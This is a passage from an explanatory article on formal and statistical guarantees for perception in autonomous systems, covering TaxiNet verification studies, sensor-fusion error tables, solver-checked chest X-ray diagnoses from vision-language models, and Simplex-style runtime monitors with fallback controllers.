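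Once engineers know the common causes, they can split the data by condition and estimate failure rates for each one. Werling and colleagues represent these dependencies as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. In one example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. To allow for chance, the researchers add one failure to each count and two to the number of trials, which gives rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, a majority vote misses about 1.1 in 100,000 pedestrians. Supporting the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100 times as much data. The calculation depends on the assumption that no common cause remains within the condition tested.

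Staged tests can also measure joint failures directly, without assuming independence. Suppose heavy rain accounts for 1 percent of encounters. If engineers stage 3,000 representative encounters in heavy rain and the channels never fail together, the joint failure rate in heavy rain is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. Heavy rain then contributes at most 1 joint failure per 100,000 encounters overall. In ordinary driving, engineers would need to record about 300,000 encounters to get 3,000 in heavy rain.

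The tests must count separate encounters, because consecutive video frames show almost the same scene. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) reports dangerous misses in 17 frames from 84 minutes of lidar recordings, but these came from only three events. Treating every frame as an independent trial would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Staged tests cover only the causes that engineers have thought of. Evidence about other causes has to come from ordinary driving with both channels recording. After 3 million hours without a joint failure, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the joint rate is below one in a million hours. To claim a rate of one in 100 million hours, the developer still needs a physical argument that no unknown common cause raises the joint rate above that level.

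## How are guarantees about perception joined to the rest of a system?

The effect of a perception error depends on where the vehicle is and what its controller does next, so a low error rate does not by itself make a vehicle safe. The same wrong estimate can be harmless in the middle of a road and dangerous at its edge. Researchers have tried three ways of connecting guarantees about perception to the safety of the whole system, all using TaxiNet as the example. TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway.

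TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A controller then tells the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. None of the three methods models the camera, because nobody has a formula for every image it might produce in every kind of weather. All three use a simple model of the controller and the aircraft, in which time advances in steps and each position or angle falls into one of a few bands.

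### Leaving the network out

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, removed the camera and the network from the model and calculated what the rest of the system needs from them. The result is the weakest assumption, a condition on the sequence of estimates that rules out every unsafe sequence and nothing else. The calculation has four steps:

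1. Check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. It did, so any remaining danger comes from perception.
2. Let the estimates take any value at every step, and find all the ways in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway or turn too far.
3. Work backwards from these failures to the estimates that make them unavoidable.
4. Forbid those estimates and allow all others.

The smallest version of the model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right), which makes nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway and points right, it has to turn left, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would take it past 35 degrees. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left: "right side, pointing right", "right side, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". All three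 are acceptable, although only the first is correct.

The aircraft can reach seven combinations of position and heading without failing. With nine possible estimates for each, there are 63 pairs of a true combination and an estimate. In the published model, the aircraft can still recover in 39 of these pairs, although the estimate is correct in only seven. The contract for perception is therefore much easier to meet than a requirement that the network always be right. Engineers can also test whether the network meets the contract, using images for which they know the aircraft's true position.

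Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network meet this assumption. They propose checking it while the aircraft moves, but a monitor cannot directly observe the true position. They therefore calculated a second assumption that involves only the estimates. In the model, the starting point is known and each command has a fixed effect, so the estimates, which determine the commands, also determine the aircraft's position. For example, if the first estimate makes the aircraft turn right, the monitor accepts only an estimate that makes it turn left next.

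The monitor can be much smaller than the system it protects. With three positions, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, confirmed that the monitored aircraft never left the safe region. But the monitor stops the aircraft whenever an estimate violates the assumption, and the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft. If a gust of wind pushes the real aircraft away from the position the monitor has calculated, an estimate that the monitor accepts may no longer be safe.

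### Replacing the network with a table

The worst-case method allows for a network that returns any output. In a second study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues measured how often TaxiNet makes each kind of error. They ran it on 11,108 images for which they knew the aircraft's true position and heading. The table shows the results for heading, as percentages of the images in each row.

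| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Straight | 30.4 | 67.5 | 2.1 |
| Right | 10.7 | 37.7 | 51.6 |

A similar table covers position, which this study divides into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide. The two tables replace the camera and the network in the model. Their size depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large for a neural network verifier.

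When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, the tables imply that the controller correctly goes straight 61 percent of the time, turns right 27 percent and turns left 12 percent. Each command leads to a new position and heading, which have their own error probabilities. Because the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state, this process is a Markov chain. Multiplying out the published probabilities gives a 1.0 percent chance of leaving the safe region within two steps and a 2.6 percent chance within three. A single step in the model can move the aircraft sideways by a whole band, so these figures are not estimates of a real accident rate.

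Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that uses values inside the network to detect images the network is likely to get wrong. The guard accepted 82.1 percent of the images. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it stops the aircraft. Heading accuracy was 70 percent on all images and 76 percent on the accepted ones. The guard reduces the chance of failure within three steps from 2.6 to 1.1 percent.

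In the model, each new picture is an independent attempt, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But pictures taken moments apart show almost the same scene in the same light, so whatever caused the first rejection may well cause the next nine.

The Markov chain has the same weakness, because it draws a new error at every step. Suppose each estimate is wrong 10 percent of the time and two wrong estimates in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. The chance that the first two estimates are both wrong is 1 percent if the errors are independent, but 10 percent if an error always persists while the scene stays the same.

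The table entries are also uncertain, since they come from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the chance of failure, but they could do so only for runs of a few steps within a two-hour limit.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) represent uncertainty in the model by giving each probability a range, and calculate the worst result the ranges allow. They then collect data where the system will operate and estimate how likely the error rates there are to fall within the ranges. The result is a two-level guarantee, such as 90 percent confidence that the chance of failure is below 2 percent. If the new place differs from the one where engineers collected the original data, the confidence falls, a sign that they should not rely on the old guarantee.

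### Separate tables for light and darkness

TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore make a separate table for each condition. They define a scenario as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, analyse each scenario once, and then join the scenarios in any order.

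A simplified example has two states, centre and edge. Each row gives the probabilities for an aircraft that starts a scenario in that state.

| Scenario and start | Ends at centre | Ends at edge | Fails on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, from centre | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bright, from edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dark, from centre | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dark, from edge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For each scenario, the two middle columns form a matrix A and the last column forms a list b. The rule for a first scenario followed by a second is

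(A₁, b₁) followed by (A₂, b₂) = (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The aircraft can fail in the first scenario, which has probability b₁, or survive it and fail in the second, which has probability A₁b₂. For an aircraft that starts at the centre in bright light and then enters darkness, the probability of failure is

0 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24.

If the dark scenario comes first, the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28. The order matters because the dark scenario often leaves the aircraft at the edge, where even the bright scenario is risky. The product A₁A₂ gives the probabilities of where a surviving aircraft ends up, so a third scenario can be added in the same way.

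This rule is exact for the model because the state at the end of one scenario contains everything needed to predict the next, so no interaction is left out. If something else carried over, such as condensation on the lens, engineers would have to add it to the state.

Watson and colleagues applied the rule to TaxiNet with scenarios of 20 steps. The table gives the percentage chance of failure over two scenarios. In each column, the aircraft has at least a 90 percent chance of starting as described, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining probability.

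| Light | Starts centred and straight | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0 | 21.5 |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3 | 45.2 |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8 | 45.5 |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1 | 61.3 |
| One table for all images | 30.7 | 39.9 |

With one table for all images, the calculated risk for a centred start is about ten times the risk of a bright run and slightly more than half the risk of a dark one. It is also lower than the risk of a run that is half bright and half dark, because a single table treats the light as changing at random from step to step.

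Analysing each scenario only once also saves time. Analysing both TaxiNet scenarios took 80 seconds, and joining them afterwards took almost no time. A standard model checker took 482 seconds to analyse a single run of 64 bright scenarios.

When the order of scenarios is unknown, Watson and colleagues use a looser bound. They look for a condition on the aircraft's state that every scenario preserves and that keeps the chance of failure in each scenario at or below ε. The chance of failure over k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. In bright light they proved this with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6 percent. For bright and dark scenarios in any order they used ε = 0.306, and the limit reaches 84 percent after five scenarios. That bound is correct but far too loose to show that the system is safe.

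Watson and colleagues also applied the method beyond cameras and lighting, to a simulated small race car that uses lidar, with each kind of track segment as a scenario. From a good start, the car had a 6.9 percent chance of failing on a loop of four right turns and a 33.8 percent chance on a loop of four left turns. They warn against taking the exact probabilities from either study literally, because the models are highly simplified.

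### What a second sensor adds

All three analyses deal with one sensor. Suppose the aircraft also had a lidar that estimated its position and heading. With five positions and three headings, there are 15 possible true states, and each sensor has 15 possible estimates. A table for the camera alone has 15 × 15 = 225 entries, one for each pair of a true state and an estimate. A table for both sensors needs an entry for every pair of estimates in every state, or 15 × 15² = 3,375. In general, if each sensor has k possible estimates, the table needs k² entries per state for two sensors and k³ for three.

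The larger table needs much more data. If 11,108 recordings were spread evenly, each entry would have about 49 recordings with one sensor but only 3 with two. The most dangerous entries, in which both sensors make the same error, are probably also among the rarest. If such an error never occurs in the roughly 740 recordings of one state, its probability could still be as high as 0.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

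Two separate tables have only 450 entries, but using them together requires assuming that the sensors' errors are independent once the true state is known. A proof without that assumption has to allow for the second sensor missing every obstacle the first one misses, so adding the second sensor would not improve the guarantee. Splitting the tables by condition makes independence more plausible but leaves less data for each table.

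Păsăreanu and colleagues treated errors in TaxiNet's two outputs, position and heading, as independent to keep their model simple, and noted that a table for the pair would be more precise. In some of Watson and colleagues' dark images, the aircraft was slightly left of the centreline and pointed straight. TaxiNet was right about both in 125 of these images, but in 765 it estimated that the aircraft was centred and pointed left, both of which are wrong. This double error is harmless with the controller from the earlier study, which turns right whether it receives the correct estimates or these wrong ones. Separate tables for position and heading don't record how often the two errors occur together, so an analysis based on them would miss how often the combined error is harmless.

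Engineers could also make a table for the output of the fusion step. If that output is still one of 15 estimates, the table has only 225 entries regardless of the number of sensors, and it accounts for every interaction between them. But replacing the camera network would change the errors in the fused output, so engineers would have to measure the whole table again.

The worst-case method has its own problem with two sensors. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects an obstacle. The weakest assumption is that at least one of them detects it, which allows three of the four possible combinations. As with the photographs and questions in the bleach example, this pattern can't be expressed as separate requirements for each sensor. The engineer has to require that one particular sensor always detects the obstacle, and the proof then makes no use of the other. Păsăreanu and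 colleagues left dividing an assumption between a camera and a lidar to future work.

A second sensor can still help a monitor. The most permissive assumption for TaxiNet involves both the true and the estimated position, and a sufficiently accurate satellite positioning system could supply a substitute for the true position. The monitor would then no longer depend on the aircraft moving exactly as the model predicts, but it would depend on the positioning system, whose errors would need their own contract.

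### Checking a diagnosis against written findings

TaxiNet passes two numbers to its controller. In a vision-language model, the boundary between perception and judgement can instead consist of text or logical symbols. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, used such a boundary to check reports on chest X-rays. A model writes a list of findings, which describes what is visible, and an impression, which gives the diagnosis. The method checks whether the diagnosis follows from the findings:

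1. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, translates the findings into a list of true and false statements. It treats any finding that the report doesn't mention as absent.
2. A simpler text search extracts the diagnoses from the impression.
3. A solver called Z3 combines the findings with a set of medical rules and the statement that a given diagnosis is false.
4. If these statements contradict each other, the findings entail the diagnosis. If they can all be true together, the diagnosis lacks support.

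For example, one rule might be that a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs) implies fluid around the lung. If the findings include a blunted angle, "there is no fluid" contradicts the rule, so the diagnosis of fluid follows. The solver can also find diagnoses that the findings entail but the impression omits. GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians checked and revised them.

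Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so an engineer using this method should also check that the findings and rules can all be true together. Otherwise, a report with contradictory findings could pass with any diagnosis.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on five collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, Indiana-IU, CheXpert-Plus, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14. The table gives average percentages based on roughly 4,000 reports per model.

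| Model | Stated diagnoses that the findings entail | Entailed diagnoses that the model states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 42.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.5 | 71.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 67.6 | 54.3 |
| Lingshu-32B | 61.8 | 42.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 53.4 | 35.9 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 53.2 | 24.1 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 47.5 | 20.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B rarely stated a diagnosis its findings did not support, but it left out more than half of the diagnoses they entailed. MedGemma-27B, a model adapted to medicine, had the best balance between these two errors. More than half of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B's diagnoses lacked support from its findings.

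The paper also reports much higher scores for "soundness", between 95 and 99 percent. These are hard to interpret because they do not fit the paper's definition of soundness as the share of stated diagnoses that the findings entail. By that definition, soundness should be exactly 100 percent after a filter removes every unsupported diagnosis, but the reported values are still between 93 and 98 percent.

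Singh and colleagues measured how such a filter affects accuracy on CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, two datasets that include correct diagnoses. The filter raised precision, the share of stated diagnoses that are correct, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points for every model. It also lowered every model's recall, the share of correct diagnoses that the model states, by 1.0 to 9.2 points.

The benefit depended heavily on the model and the data. On NIH-CXR14, the filter raised MedGemma-27B's precision by 17.8 points and lowered its recall by 3.3. On CheXpert, it raised Lingshu-7B's precision by only 0.3 points and lowered its recall by 9.2. There, the diagnoses it removed were correct almost as often as those it kept. Singh and colleagues consider the trade clinically useful because false diagnoses lead to unnecessary procedures, but missed diagnoses can also do serious harm. Showing the radiologist a warning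 instead of removing the diagnosis would keep it visible.

The solver proves only that the diagnosis follows from the translated findings and the rules. It doesn't examine the image, so if the model reports a blunted angle that isn't there, the solver will confirm the false diagnosis of fluid. In the proposed workflow, a radiologist checks the findings against the X-ray.

There is also no proof that the translation is faithful. Experts checked 100 translations and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. The medical rules may contain mistakes too, although clinicians reviewed them.

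Adding the probabilities of these failures gives an upper bound on the combined risk, even if the failures are not independent. Suppose 10 percent of reports contain a wrong finding, 3 percent are translated incorrectly, and 1 percent are affected by a wrong rule. Then at most 14 percent of reports can contain a wrong diagnosis that passes the solver for one of these reasons. The sum has no term for faulty reasoning because the solver rules it out, but the total still depends mainly on the accuracy of the model's perception.

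### Monitors and a fallback controller

In an October 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose a similar boundary for cars, drones and other machines. They recommend that perception produce an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects and the relations between them, because formal tools can analyze such a description but can do little with the vectors inside a large model. For each object, the description should include the model's confidence, when and where the information is valid, and the evidence for it. If the model can't identify something, it should output "unknown" instead of a guess.

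A contract for perception can include assumptions that a monitor checks while the system runs. For instance, the assumptions might be that the camera image is less than 0.1 seconds old and that the estimated position error is below 1 metre. If either assumption fails, the system stops relying on the contract's guarantee.

To keep the machine safe, the agenda uses the Simplex architecture, an established design with two controllers. The first normally operates the machine and is capable, but it is too complicated to verify. The second is simple enough to verify and takes a cautious action, such as braking or hovering. The monitor either blocks individual unsafe commands or switches control to the second controller.

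The switch to the fallback controller must happen while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and the switch take half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to brake. If the estimated distance to an obstacle can also be 2 metres too high, the monitor must switch when the estimate is still at least 52 metres. The safety proof has to cover the monitor, the delay and the braking, but not the controller that normally drives.

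The system's safety still depends on perception. The agenda gives the example of a pedestrian who is missing from the description of the scene. Even if all later reasoning about that description is correct, the car may hit the pedestrian. A monitor that receives only the list of objects can't detect that one is missing, and the fallback controller won't brake for someone who isn't on the list. A monitor with a separate lidar could detect something solid where the camera's list shows an empty road, although darkness, a shared clock or another common cause might still affect both.

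Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some conditions are impossible to monitor because they depend on the future or on something no sensor measures, and that others take too long to check. Engineers have to set many alarm thresholds by testing, so those thresholds rest on evidence rather than proof. A translation step can also turn an uncertain observation into a definite statement, which later components then treat as fact. They call for new theory on how uncertainty passes from one component to the next and on how to check that several sensors agree. They set out a research programme but do not test the complete design.

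Stopping is also not always safe or acceptable. The TaxiNet monitor can halt an aircraft on the ground, but an aircraft about to land needs a different fallback. If a fallback activates too often, people may switch it off.

### What a narrow interface discards

Proofs are easier when perception passes little information to the rest of the system. In the TaxiNet example, dividing the taxiway into 101 positions instead of three made the model more than 900 times larger. But passing less information also limits which properties a proof can cover. TaxiNet gives the controller only a position and a heading, so no analysis of the controller can show that the aircraft will stop for a vehicle on the taxiway.

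Whether a boundary is wide enough depends on both modalities. Suppose two images produce the same symbols, but some question is safe to answer for only one of them. No later component can treat both cases correctly, because it receives the same symbols and question in each. The symbols are sufficient only if any two images that share them have the same safe answers to every permitted question. This is why one bit was enough for the water and the bleach, while the ten medicines needed four bits.

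For a chatbot that accepts any question, almost any visible detail can matter, such as the colour of a traffic light, the expiry date on a packet or a crack in a ladder. A fixed list of symbols that covered every possible question would have to contain most of what is in the picture and would be about as hard to verify as the picture itself.

The same problem affects the clinical method, which records each finding as true or false. A nodule may produce the same symbol whether it is 3 millimetres or 3 centimetres wide. Information from outside the image can matter too. An X-ray that shows one side of the chest as completely white may be expected in a patient whose lung a surgeon has removed, but may indicate an emergency in another patient. A rule can distinguish these cases only if it also receives the patient's history.

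A system can choose what to look for based on the user's question instead of checking a long fixed list. If a user asks "Can I cross now?", the system uses the vision model to check whether the light is red and whether any cars are coming, then applies a verified rule to the results. Each question needs only a few facts from the vision model, and the rule is easy to check. But someone now has to show that the system checks for the right details for every combination of image and question. If it never checks for an approaching tram, the answer can be dangerous even when every later step meets its contract.

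Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the system does. If a crossing assistant accepts only a few kinds of question, experts can review the list of relevant details it needs, and the assistant can refuse to answer whenever one of them is unknown. The restriction makes the assistant less useful than a general chatbot, but it gives the contract a definite set of image-question pairs to cover.
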